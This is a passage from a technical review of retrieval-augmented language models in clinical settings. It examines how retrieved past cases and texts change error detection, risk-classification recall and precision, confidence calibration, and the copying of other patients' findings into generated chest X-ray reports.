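Similar examples did help the model find the sentence with the error. The summary reports a 5% to 10% increase in recall, but for GPT-4.1 the gain over random examples was less than two percentage points. Added up across error types, its results show 296 of the 475 sentences found with similar examples and 288 with random ones.

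Ahmed and colleagues attribute the fall in false alarms to the correct texts among the examples. About 44% of the training texts contain no error. A model checking for mistakes may flag an ordinary sentence such as "The patient was started on lisinopril", a common blood pressure drug. If a similar text includes such a sentence and is labelled correct, the label is evidence that the sentence is not an error. A random example is less likely to contain a comparable sentence.

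This is plausible, but the team based it on reading the models' answers and did not vary the share of correct examples or remove them. Similar examples could also have helped by supplying medical knowledge. For instance, a correct text about hypertrophic cardiomyopathy pairs the disease with its typical signs, which the model can use to detect a wrong diagnosis in another text.

With random examples, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were both about 71% accurate, but GPT-5 flagged far more texts. It caught 96% of the errors and, judging by its accuracy, also flagged about 55% of the correct texts. GPT-4.1 caught 67% of the errors and flagged 24% of the correct texts. Similar examples reduced GPT-5's false alarms from about 247 to 216, while the number of errors it caught fell only from 455 to 451.

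### Checking replies to patients

The clearest case of better discrimination comes from a study at Stanford Health Care, where a language model drafts replies to patients who write to their doctors online. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a second model looked for errors in the drafts, choosing from 59 types, such as missing safety advice or a reply that leaves part of the question unanswered.

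In the enhanced version, called RAEC, the checker also sees up to five earlier messages from patients and the replies that clinicians sent. The program looks for messages to the same doctor, department and specialty and ranks them by cosine similarity. The retrieved cases are therefore examples of how that doctor's practice handled similar questions. One physician reviewed 100 drafts, and the team compared the checker's error labels with the physician's:

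| | Without past messages | With past messages |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged, of 100 | 43 | 36 |
| Error labels assigned | 132 | 134 |
| Labels that matched the physician's | 30 | 59 |
| Physician's labels missed | 72 | 43 |
| Sensitivity | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Precision | 22.7% | 44.0% |

The checker assigned almost the same number of labels, but about twice as many matched. A lower threshold could not produce this result. The past replies seem to have helped it recognise which shortcomings the physician would consider errors.

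The benefit was smaller when the team grouped the 59 error types into five broader domains. Sensitivity rose from 57.5% to 64.4% and precision from 46.7% to 59.5%. Much of the gain therefore came from naming the error correctly once the checker had detected a problem.

The enhanced checker may also have missed more of the faulty drafts. The physician found errors in 57 drafts. A checker that flags 36 drafts can catch at most 63% of those, and one that flags 43 can catch at most 75%. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged drafts were among the 57. For a doctor who rereads every flagged draft in full, that number matters more than whether the label is right.

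The correct answers also rest on one physician's judgment. The team did not test random past replies, so some of the improvement may have come from examples of how clinicians at Stanford usually write, which almost any set of their replies could provide.

In a larger set of 1,570 drafts, past messages reduced the number the checker flagged from 350 to 307. The share of error labels for ambiguous or conflicting instructions fell from 28% to 22.7%, and the physician's review suggested that many of those had been false alarms. The shares for lack of empathy and for messages that were too short rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the clinicians' writing style in the retrieved replies. If so, the past replies affected what the checker counted as an error as well as how many errors it reported.

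### Detecting risk in mental-health chats

In mental health, missing a warning sign can be much worse than raising a false alarm. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, tested retrieval in Wysa, a commercial chatbot that offers techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. All of them work for Wysa, so the company was evaluating its own product. Six models sorted 1,680 messages from real and synthetic chats into six categories of safety problem, such as panic attacks, child abuse and attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and a seventh category for "no risk".

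The paper's discussion section describes the retrieved material as expert knowledge and clinical protocols, but according to its methods section, the team built the searchable collection from chat data that clinicians had labelled. The models therefore seem to have seen earlier exchanges with their risk categories. These are closer to retrieved cases than to guidelines, although they are much shorter than a patient's record.

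GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest of the six models, improved the most. Without retrieval it identified only 4 of 148 messages about child abuse and labelled nearly all the others as harmless. With retrieval it identified 74, and its precision in that category also rose, from 66.7% to 79.6%, so the retrieved material did more than increase the number of positive answers. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 73%.

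With retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, mostly became more likely to label messages as risky. Its recall for panic attacks rose from 56.3% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 90.7% to 63.5%. For every 100 real panic attacks, it labelled about 62 messages as panic attacks without retrieval and about 136 with it, and roughly 40% of the additional labels were correct. It also put 24.8% of the harmless messages in a risk category, up from 9.9%, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly.

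Gupta and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because a flag in Wysa directs the user to helplines and other crisis resources, while a missed crisis gets no such response. That is reasonable, but if harmless messages make up a larger share of everyday use than of the test, precision will be lower than in these figures. The full product also has rule-based filters and human review, which the team left out to measure retrieval alone.

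### Two citations that do not support the claim

Gupta and colleagues write that their result agrees with two earlier studies in which retrieval improved sensitivity compared with a model alone. Neither study retrieved other patients' cases, and neither supports the claim well.

Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, searched the target patient's own notes. Their program, CLEAR, finds medical terms related to a question, such as whether the patient is homeless or has liver disease, and gives the model the 150 words on either side of each match. Average F1 was 0.90 with CLEAR, 0.86 when an embedding search was used on the same notes, and 0.79 when the model read them in full. Lopez and colleagues showed that shorter, better chosen passages make facts easier to extract. They did not compare a model given retrieved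 information with one relying on its own knowledge.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MEGA-RAG*, retrieved general knowledge to answer 890 questions about public health with a yes or no. The sources were research papers, documents from the World Health Organization, and a database of biomedical facts. The results contradict the claim about sensitivity:

| | Recall | Precision | Missed yes answers | False yes answers |
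|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.0% | 68.2% | 72 | 224 |
| Standard retrieval | 62.0% | 73.9% | 210 | 121 |
| MEGA-RAG | 83.0% | 75.4% | 71 | 114 |

Standard retrieval made the model answer yes much less often. It nearly halved false positives but almost tripled false negatives. MEGA-RAG, which compares several draft answers and searches again if they conflict, recovered most of the lost recall. Its reported figures are inconsistent, since 71 false negatives would mean a recall of about 87%, but even that would only equal the recall of the model alone. Xu and colleagues describe MEGA-RAG's recall as the highest in their comparison, although their table gives a higher figure for the model without retrieval.

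### What decides the direction

Retrieved material can therefore make a model more likely to answer yes or more likely to answer no, depending partly on the answers it contains. Past prescriptions list the drugs a patient received but rarely those the doctor rejected, so they mostly give the model drugs to add. An error-free note or a reply that a clinician was willing to send is an example of acceptable text, so it gives the model a reason not to flag similar text. Labelled messages about abuse or panic can show the model how people hint at a crisis without naming it.

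The balance of the answers in the examples also matters, as the cancer experiments suggested, but models don't simply copy it. GPT-4.1 flagged 46% of the MEDEC test texts without examples, the same number with random examples, and slightly fewer with similar ones. Copying the balance should have raised the number, because about 56% of the training texts contain an error.

The effect also depends on what the model does without cases. On MIMIC-IV, Llama without cases named only about one drug class for every three that doctors prescribed, so it could add many correct ones. Qwen already listed about the right number of Parkinson's drugs, and the drugs it added when given cases lowered its precision. In the chat study, GPT-4.1 nano missed nearly all the child abuse without retrieval and improved a great deal with it. GPT-5 mini was the most accurate model without retrieval, and its overall accuracy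 rose by less than two points.

Researchers could separate the two effects by holding the number of positive answers constant. In a drug study, they could ask the model without cases to list as many drugs as it does with cases, then compare how many are correct. For yes-or-no questions, they could adjust the threshold, as in the cancer experiments, until the totals match. The totals hardly changed for the message checker and for GPT-4.1 with random examples, so both happen to come close to this comparison, and in both the share of correct flags rose. Neither the Parkinson's study nor the chat study includes such a comparison, so it is unknown how much of their gain in recall could have come from a longer list or a lower threshold.

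## Whether retrieved cases make a model overconfident

Retrieved cases can change both a model's answers and how sure it seems of them. If five similar patients all died, the model may treat the current patient's death as almost certain, although five cases are weak evidence. A doctor may not double-check an answer that comes with 95% confidence. The few studies that put past patients in the prompt and measured confidence found both increases and decreases. Most of the other evidence comes from general texts, not patients' records.

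### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence can mean the probability a model gives to its answer, as in the risk scores that Zhan and colleagues computed for cancer patients. Users don't normally see this number. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found that most raw probabilities were close to 0 or 1 in tests on sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia.

Confidence can also mean a percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 2,000 medical exam questions and asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. This method requires no access to a model's internals. But the rating is generated text, and one model's 90 may mean something different from another's.

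Finally, a model's wording can sound sure, as in "this is clearly sepsis" instead of "this may be sepsis". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well such wording matches actual likelihoods. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, but most other models did much worse. When models had to describe how uncertain an estimate was, none scored above 0.40.

Training can improve how models word their confidence. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) tested models that label each diagnosis as low, medium or high confidence. One model gave wrong diagnoses labelled high confidence in 17.4% of its answers. A version trained differently did so in 3.1%, and 82.2% of its high-confidence diagnoses were correct. Those two figures imply that it labelled only about one answer in six as high confidence, so it also used the label much less often.

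### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. The accuracy and average confidence in that bin are $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into two bins:

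| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 40 | 60% | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac{60}{100}(0.15)+\tfrac{40}{100}(0.05)=0.11$$

This model is overconfident in both bins, but ECE does not show the direction of a gap. If 26 of the 40 answers in the second bin had been correct, the model would have been underconfident there and the ECE would still be 0.11. To detect overconfidence, researchers also have to compare average confidence (78% in the original example) with accuracy (67%).

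ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. AUROC measures that separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Without retrieval, the six models that Boie and colleagues tested had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.06 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.127 (GPT-4o). Accuracy was a poor predictor of calibration. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, with 90.4% of answers correct, but it was overconfident and ranked fifth for calibration.

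Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to predictions about patients. The medical model in *MedJev* (2026) had an ECE of 0.039 on one set of exam questions. For deaths in hospital, it predicted an average risk of 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died, and its ECE was 0.286. For risk predictions like these, ECE uses the share of patients who had the outcome instead of accuracy.

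### Why agreeing cases can mislead

Suppose that four of the five patients most similar to the target patient died. It is tempting to conclude that the target patient's risk is about 80%, but so few cases leave a wide range of possible death rates. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate that range, uses the observed share $\hat p$, the number of patients $n$, and $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval:

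$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With the same share of deaths, the interval narrows slowly as the number of patients grows:

| Deaths among similar patients | 95% interval for the death rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |

Even these intervals may be too narrow. They are calculated as if the cases were drawn independently from all patients like the target, but a search returns the closest matches, which may also be unusually similar to each other.

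Agreement among all the retrieved cases is weaker evidence than it seems when one outcome is much more common. In the cancer experiments, all five similar patients had the same outcome for nearly half of the records, and that outcome was almost always survival. But if 16% of patients die, five patients chosen at random will all survive 42% of the time ($0.84^5$). When none of the five died, the 95% Wilson interval for the death rate runs from 0% to 43%.

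Similar cases can also lead a model to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 16% of patients with a certain cancer die within 90 days, and that spread to the liver multiplies the odds of death by four. The target patient's note says the cancer has spread to the liver, which raises the odds from 0.19 to 0.76 and the risk from 16% to 43%. The search then finds five past patients, partly because their cancer had also spread to the liver. Two of them died within 90 days, which is about what a 43% risk predicts, so the estimate should barely change. If the model treats the cases as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, its estimate rises to 75%.

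The cases would add information if the model's estimate of the effect of liver spread were wrong, for example if patients at this hospital did much better than expected. The model should then use the cases to correct that estimate, without counting the effect a second time.

It is hard to tell from the cancer experiments whether models double-count in this way. In Zhan and colleagues' regression, similar cases reduced the weight of the patient's own note. This doesn't rule out double counting, because the weights are in standard deviations and so don't show whether the scores became more extreme.

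### Measurements with past patients

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration with and without similar patients as context. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks, with 1,500 patients each. The models had to predict whether, within 24 hours, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home or an emergency patient in MIMIC-IV would move to intensive care.

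The models read tables of data such as age, vital signs and earlier hospital visits, not doctors' notes. In the version with cases, the prompt also included five similar patients and their outcomes. The program chose them from a separate part of the sample by first grouping patients with similar data and then taking the closest ones. A lower Brier score is better:

| | AUROC, no cases | AUROC, five cases | Brier score, no cases | Brier score, five cases |
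|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going home, GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.477 |
| Going home, GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.638 | 0.251 | 0.246 |
| Intensive care, GPT-3.5 | 0.517 | 0.608 | 0.060 | 0.078 |
| Intensive care, GPT-4 | 0.602 | 0.610 | 0.219 | 0.152 |

Providing similar patients as context improved GPT-4's Brier score on both tasks and worsened GPT-3.5's on both. The study's calibration curves, which plot predicted against observed rates, show the same pattern.

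The intensive care results are the most informative. GPT-4's AUROC hardly changed, so most of the improvement in its Brier score probably came from better calibration. GPT-3.5 ranked patients better, but its Brier score got worse, which suggests its probabilities moved further from the true rates.

The study by Brown and colleagues is direct evidence that similar cases can affect calibration, but it doesn't show that they cause overconfidence. A Brier score can worsen because a model is too sure in both directions or because it overestimates the risk for everyone. The study also didn't compare similar cases with random ones, and both models date from 2022 and 2023. Neither model was reliable enough for the task. A conventional model trained on local data had Brier scores of 0.134 and 0.042. In predicting whether patients would go home, GPT-3.5 scored worse than 0.25, the score from giving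 every patient a 50% chance.

The clearest sign of overconfidence comes from *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025), which used MIMIC-IV data on 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit. The study gave four sizes of Qwen3 each patient's laboratory results from the first 48 hours and asked for the probability that the patient would die in hospital. The prompt included 0, 20 or 50 randomly chosen past patients with their outcomes.

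The team scored the answers by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. This measure punishes confident mistakes severely. A survivor with a stated risk of 10% adds 0.11 to the total, one with a risk of 95% adds 3.0, and one with a risk of 99% adds 4.6. Giving everyone 50% would yield an average of 0.69. With the basic prompt, the averages were:

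| | No examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Examples helped the smallest model, which had done worse than the 50% rule without them. Twenty examples clearly hurt the two mid-sized models, and with 50 they did better than with 20 but still worse than with none. The largest model changed little with 20 examples and improved somewhat with 50.

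Much of the damage came from a small group of patients who looked very ill on admission but survived. After reading the examples, the models estimated a very high risk of death for these patients. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the models matched them to the pattern of deaths in the examples and gave too little weight to medical knowledge and to how rare death was overall.

Retrieving similar patients could make this worse by filling the prompt with other very ill patients, many of whom died. It could also help by finding very ill patients who lived. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

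A sentence of instruction sometimes worked better than examples. Doctors often skip a test because they have no reason to worry, so a missing result can be a good sign. When the prompt explained this and included no examples, the 14B model's log-loss fell to 0.43. With the same explanation and 50 examples, it was 0.52.

Examples also raised confidence in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study in which models had to work out where in the brain a patient's epileptic seizures began. The researchers calculated confidence from how the models spread probability over the possible regions. It was 13.75% higher with worked examples than without them, and 21% higher when the examples included reasoning written by an epilepsy specialist. Higher confidence is justified if accuracy rises to match, but the researchers warn that confident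 answers could still be wrong.

### When examples make scores less extreme

Models can be badly overconfident without any retrieved cases, and adding cases may then help. In the cancer experiments, when the model saw only the patient's note, Zhan and colleagues had to set thresholds of 0.998 or higher for predicting death to get the best accuracy. About 8.9% of patients scored above these thresholds, so the model gave them at least a 99.8% risk of death.

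The model rated death as almost certain for 8.9 of every 100 patients. Flagging these patients was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than predicting survival for everyone, so correct flags outnumbered false ones by 2.9 per 100 patients. From these published averages, about 5.9 of the 8.9 flagged patients died within 90 days, and the other 3.0, about a third, were still alive.

Adding examples improved the Brier score even though the ranking got worse, so the model's scores must have moved closer to the observed rates overall. Zhan and colleagues warn that these scores are still not calibrated risks.

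Random examples had the same effect, so similarity wasn't the reason. Most of the patients in the examples had survived, which may have indicated to the model that death was fairly uncommon. A sentence stating the death rate for that cancer might have the same effect without the extra text, and would be a useful control in future studies.

A hospital that has patients with known outcomes can also recalibrate the scores directly, by fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the death rate observed at that score. If the curve always rises, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration avoids the loss in ranking that examples caused in the cancer experiments.

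In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, recalibration brought the language models' Brier scores close to those of the best conventional methods. However, one common type of recalibration curve squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range and made the predictions less useful for decisions about gastric cancer and leukaemia. A curve may also work only for the task it was fitted to, since the calibration settings in *MedJev* did not reliably transfer from one test to another.

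### Confidence with general texts

Studies of general texts are more common, but they are less direct evidence about past cases. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested nine models on medical multiple-choice questions. They placed chosen texts in the prompt rather than running a real search. The prompt contained either an explanation that supported the right answer, that explanation with two irrelevant texts, or three irrelevant texts taken from other questions.

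The team measured the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. The table gives averages for three of the models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option exam questions. In these runs, the texts came before the question.

| | No texts | Supporting explanation | Three irrelevant texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, right answers | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3.5, wrong answers | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
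| Llama-2-70B, right answers | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-70B, wrong answers | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, right answers | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, wrong answers | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant texts rarely raised confidence. That holds for the two Llama models but not for Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, which became far more confident in its wrong answers. They nevertheless praise Phi-3.5 for distinguishing relevant texts from irrelevant ones.

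The comparison is imperfect because adding texts changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the averages for wrong answers with and without them cover different questions. The models are also old. The study mainly shows that the same text can raise one model's confidence and lower another's.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied confidence stated as a percentage instead. They gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters general-knowledge questions, each with three Wikipedia passages. The average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. These figures alone don't show that retrieval caused the poor calibration, because they all come from prompts with retrieved passages.

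In a more informative, controlled experiment, the prompt always contained a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two distracting passages written by another language model. The distracting passages were irrelevant, covered the same topic without helping, or supported a wrong answer.

Contradictory passages did the most harm. They raised the expected calibration error of two models by an average of 31.6% and 35.1%, while the models' stated confidence stayed about the same. Irrelevant passages and unhelpful ones on the same topic raised average confidence, although they added no support for the answer.

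As a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained the models on about 2,000 examples. The models learned to judge how useful each passage was, and whether the passages agreed, before giving an answer and a percentage. The training followed three rules:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should rely on what it learned in training.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should ignore them.
- If no passage helps, it should answer as if there were none.

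The team reports that this improved ECE by 10.9% on the type of question used in training and by 8.0% on other types.

These rules don't transfer easily to past cases. Another patient's record never contains the answer to a question about the target patient's future, so a strict version of the third rule would discard every case. The first rule would discard cases whenever similar patients had different outcomes, even though such records don't contradict each other. If two of five similar patients died, that mix of outcomes is useful evidence of uncertainty. A model needs to learn how much weight to give past cases as well as when to ignore them.

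*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) uses retrieved text to calculate the confidence score. Its program, MedConf, starts with a provisional diagnosis and retrieves medical knowledge about the usual symptoms of that condition. The model then lists which of the patient's symptoms support the diagnosis, which contradict it, and which expected symptoms are missing. The program combines these into a score. A version that retrieved past cases could list the differences between the past patient and the current one, much as CASEY did in the 1980s.

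*Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Arzehgar, Varasteh Yazdi and colleagues, 2026) does not show that retrieval causes overconfidence, though it is easy to misread that way. The study tested four models on the records of 169 patients with inherited immune disorders at a hospital in Mashhad, Iran. The models placed each patient in one of ten disease classes and gave a confidence score. The retrieved passages came from a textbook and an expert classification of these diseases, not from other patients' records.

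The paper calls the models overconfident because they almost never answered "I don't know" when the prompt allowed it. Only DeepSeek-R1 did so, three times. This suggests the models judge uncertainty poorly, but the researchers did not measure calibration error or show that retrieval made overconfidence worse.

Their other results suggest the opposite. With the best retrieval method, the AUC based on the models' confidence scores rose in all eight comparisons, for example from 0.64 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1 with basic patient information. The scores distinguished the disease classes better, although they could still have been too high.

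### Retrieving only when the model is unsure

Some systems try to avoid harmful retrieval by searching only when the model has low confidence. This works only if low confidence identifies the questions where retrieval would help. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three sets of 500 questions. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered each question once without retrieval and once with five documents from a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, which differ from both pat
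 records and ordinary reference texts. The AUROC in the table measures how well the model's confidence before retrieval separated right answers from wrong ones.

| | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam questions | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology questions | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

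Confidence was informative on the first two sets, where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist questions, retrieval helped a great deal but confidence was no better than guessing, and the best policy was to search every time.

Neither asking the model to rate its certainty from 1 to 5 nor comparing its repeated answers solved the problem. When the team tested five larger models in the same way, Qwen3.7-Plus had the best AUROC on specialist questions, at 0.614. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.408, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

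She and colleagues measured confidence before retrieval, so their results don't show whether the documents made the model overconfident. They do show that a system that adds past cases only when the model's confidence is low could skip the patients for whom the cases would be most useful. TreatRAG instead adds cases only when the pool contains a close enough match, regardless of the model's confidence, but a close match isn't always helpful.

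### A system's record on similar patients

Past cases can also help doctors judge how far to trust a model's answer, without being added to its prompt. A program finds earlier patients who resemble the current one, checks how often the model was right about them, and shows the doctor the result. For example, a model might be right about 90% of all patients but only 60% of those with a rare combination of illnesses. For a patient with that combination, the second figure is more relevant.

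*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of presenting an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, even though people didn't report understanding the system any better. Showing past cases helped most when the system was confident and wrong.

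This result warrants caution. The journal, *Medical Research Archives*, labels the article as peer-reviewed, but its records show submission on 25 September 2026 and publication on 30 September, which leaves little time for a thorough review. The abstract also describes the 272 people as participants, not physicians, so doctors might respond differently.

Other evidence is less favourable to showing people an AI's past performance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several displays and measured whether people followed the AI's advice more when it was right than when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved this. A chart of its past performance made it slightly worse, though the change could have been due to chance. The two studies are compatible if people benefit from seeing the AI's record on similar cases but not its overall record.

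There is also some evidence that a program can estimate its own errors from cases that people have checked. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), reviewers checked patients in rounds while a program estimated the error rate among those still unchecked. The estimate fell to 5% after reviewers had checked a median of 56% of the patients. The actual error rate at that point was 2.1%, so the program overestimated the error rate, which is safer than underestimating it.

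For a single patient, the small number of similar cases is again a problem. If the system was right about four of the five most similar patients, its true accuracy on such patients could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. Showing only "80% accurate on similar patients" would give the doctor a false sense of precision, so the display should also include the number of cases. To calculate the accuracy, a hospital would need to record the system's past answers and what happened to those patients.

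## Findings carried over from another patient's record

A retrieval-induced finding is one that appears in a retrieved case but is not true of the target patient. For example, a model given a correct radiology report that one man has a catheter in his chest might write that a different patient, who has none, also has one. Errors in the past record itself are a separate problem.

Carrying over a finding also differs from drawing an inference. The deaths of five similar patients are some evidence about the target patient's risk, and a diagnosis from a similar case may be worth considering. But another patient's record can't establish whether the target patient has a catheter, a pacemaker or a penicillin allergy.

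### A test with chest X-rays

Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured this error directly. They had a model write radiology reports for 100 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. The model was LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. It wrote three reports for each study:

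- one from the image alone
- one from the image and the reports on the three most similar X-rays in a pool of 400
- one from the image and three mismatched reports, which the team chose because they shared no condition with the target.

BioMedCLIP, an embedding model for medical images and text, ranked the pool by similarity. No patient had X-rays in both the pool and the test set.

The program CheXbert then sorted the contents of every report into 14 categories, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and medical devices. The team counted a finding as unsupported if the radiologist's report on that X-ray did not contain it, and as retrieval-induced if at least one retrieved report contained it. F1 here compares the model's findings with the radiologist's.

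| | Image alone | Similar reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for findings | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Outputs with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Outputs with a retrieval-induced finding | 0% | 76% | 98% |

The image-only rate is 0% by definition, because those prompts contained no retrieved reports. A fairer baseline is how often the model's own mistakes would match the retrieved reports by chance. To estimate this, the team compared the image-only outputs with the reports the model would have received in the other two conditions. In 18% of cases, the output contained an unsupported finding that also appeared in those reports, so chance explains at most a modest part of the 76% and 98% rates.

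A radiologist read one patient's X-ray as normal, and the model also reported nothing wrong when given only the image. When it was also given similar reports retrieved from other patients, it added a lung lesion that appeared only in those reports. It added six false findings when the retrieved reports were mismatched.

Similar reports also doubled F1, and in 55 of the 100 studies they led the model to include a true finding that it had missed from the image alone. But this doesn't show that the model was combining the reports with the image. On average, 27.2% of the conditions in the similar reports were also true of the target, and the reports covered 60.4% of the target's conditions. A program that never looked at the X-ray and listed everything in the three reports would therefore have an F1 of about

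$$\frac{2\times 0.272\times 0.604}{0.272+0.604}\approx 0.38$$

The comparison is rough because the two averages cover slightly different sets of X-rays, but the figure is close to the model's 0.402, so copying alone could explain most of the improvement. The results with mismatched reports also suggest copying. A model that relied on the image over conflicting text would have kept an F1 of about 0.2, but LLaVA-1.5's fell to 0.043.

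### Whole sentences from other patients

The model often copied the wording as well as the finding. At least eight consecutive words from a retrieved report, absent from the radiologist's report on the target, appeared in 95% of outputs when the prompt contained similar reports and in all outputs when it contained mismatched ones. The longest copied run in an output was typically 17 words, and the maximum was 70. Standard radiology phrasing doesn't explain the matches, because no output contained such a run when the model was given only the image.

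One copied passage read "right sided PICC line tip is in the cavoatrial junction". A PICC line is a long, thin catheter that runs from a vein in the arm to just above the heart. Other copied passages described a large goitre (a swollen thyroid gland) and a missing right breast. A doctor who read about the missing breast in a new patient's report might conclude that the patient had once had breast cancer.

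The 95% figure measures copying, not error, because a copied sentence can also be true of the target patient, for instance if it says that the lungs are clear. Idoko and colleagues describe the copied passages as specific to individual patients, but they give examples rather than a count.

The 76% could be too high, since radiologists don't mention everything they see and a finding missing from their report may still be real. It could also be too low. CheXbert has no category for a goitre or a missing breast, so the model could copy either without adding to the count.

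### Why normal X-rays are vulnerable

According to the radiologists' reports, 28 of the 100 test X-rays showed none of the conditions. For 24 of these, at least one of the three retrieved reports described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues conclude that image embeddings mostly reflect anatomy and how staff took the X-ray, so a healthy chest can look very similar to a diseased one.

The mix of cases in the pool may be a simpler explanation. The team does not report how many of the 400 X-rays were normal. If 28% were, as in the test set, three reports drawn at random would include an abnormal one 98% of the time ($1-0.28^3$). The search returned at least one abnormal report for 24 of the 28 normal X-rays (86%), which would be somewhat better than chance. It also found a report with a shared condition for 55 of the 72 abnormal X-rays. The similarity score therefore seems to carry some information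 about disease, but too little to reliably find three normal reports when most of the pool is abnormal.

Either explanation supports the team's advice that hospitals pay attention to how many normal cases a pool contains. The team worries most about hospitals with few radiologists, which have the most to gain from automated reports but may have only a few hundred past reports to search. The harm there would be mainly to healthy people, who could be sent for unnecessary scans and referrals.

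The study did not include reports drawn at random from the pool as a control, so it does not show whether similar reports cause fewer false findings than random ones, or only fewer than reports chosen to conflict with the image.

### Similarity scores as a filter

An obvious safeguard is to discard retrieved cases with low similarity scores. PACE-RAG, for example, accepts only cases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MMed-RAG*, use a relative rule for medical images. Their program goes down the ranked list and compares each score $S_i$ with the next one:

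$$u_i=\log\frac{S_i}{S_{i+1}}$$

When $u_i$ exceeds a set limit, the score has dropped sharply and the program discards the rest of the list.

In the chest X-ray study, the similarity score of the best match barely predicted whether the output would contain a retrieval-induced finding. The average score was 0.944 when it did and 0.941 when it did not. Idoko and colleagues sorted the 100 X-ray studies into four groups by similarity. From the lowest scores to the highest, the shares with such a finding were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%.

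The best-match scores all lay between 0.860 and 0.979, so nearly every X-ray appeared to have a close match. A limit of 0.9 would be of little use here, although it may work better with another embedding model.

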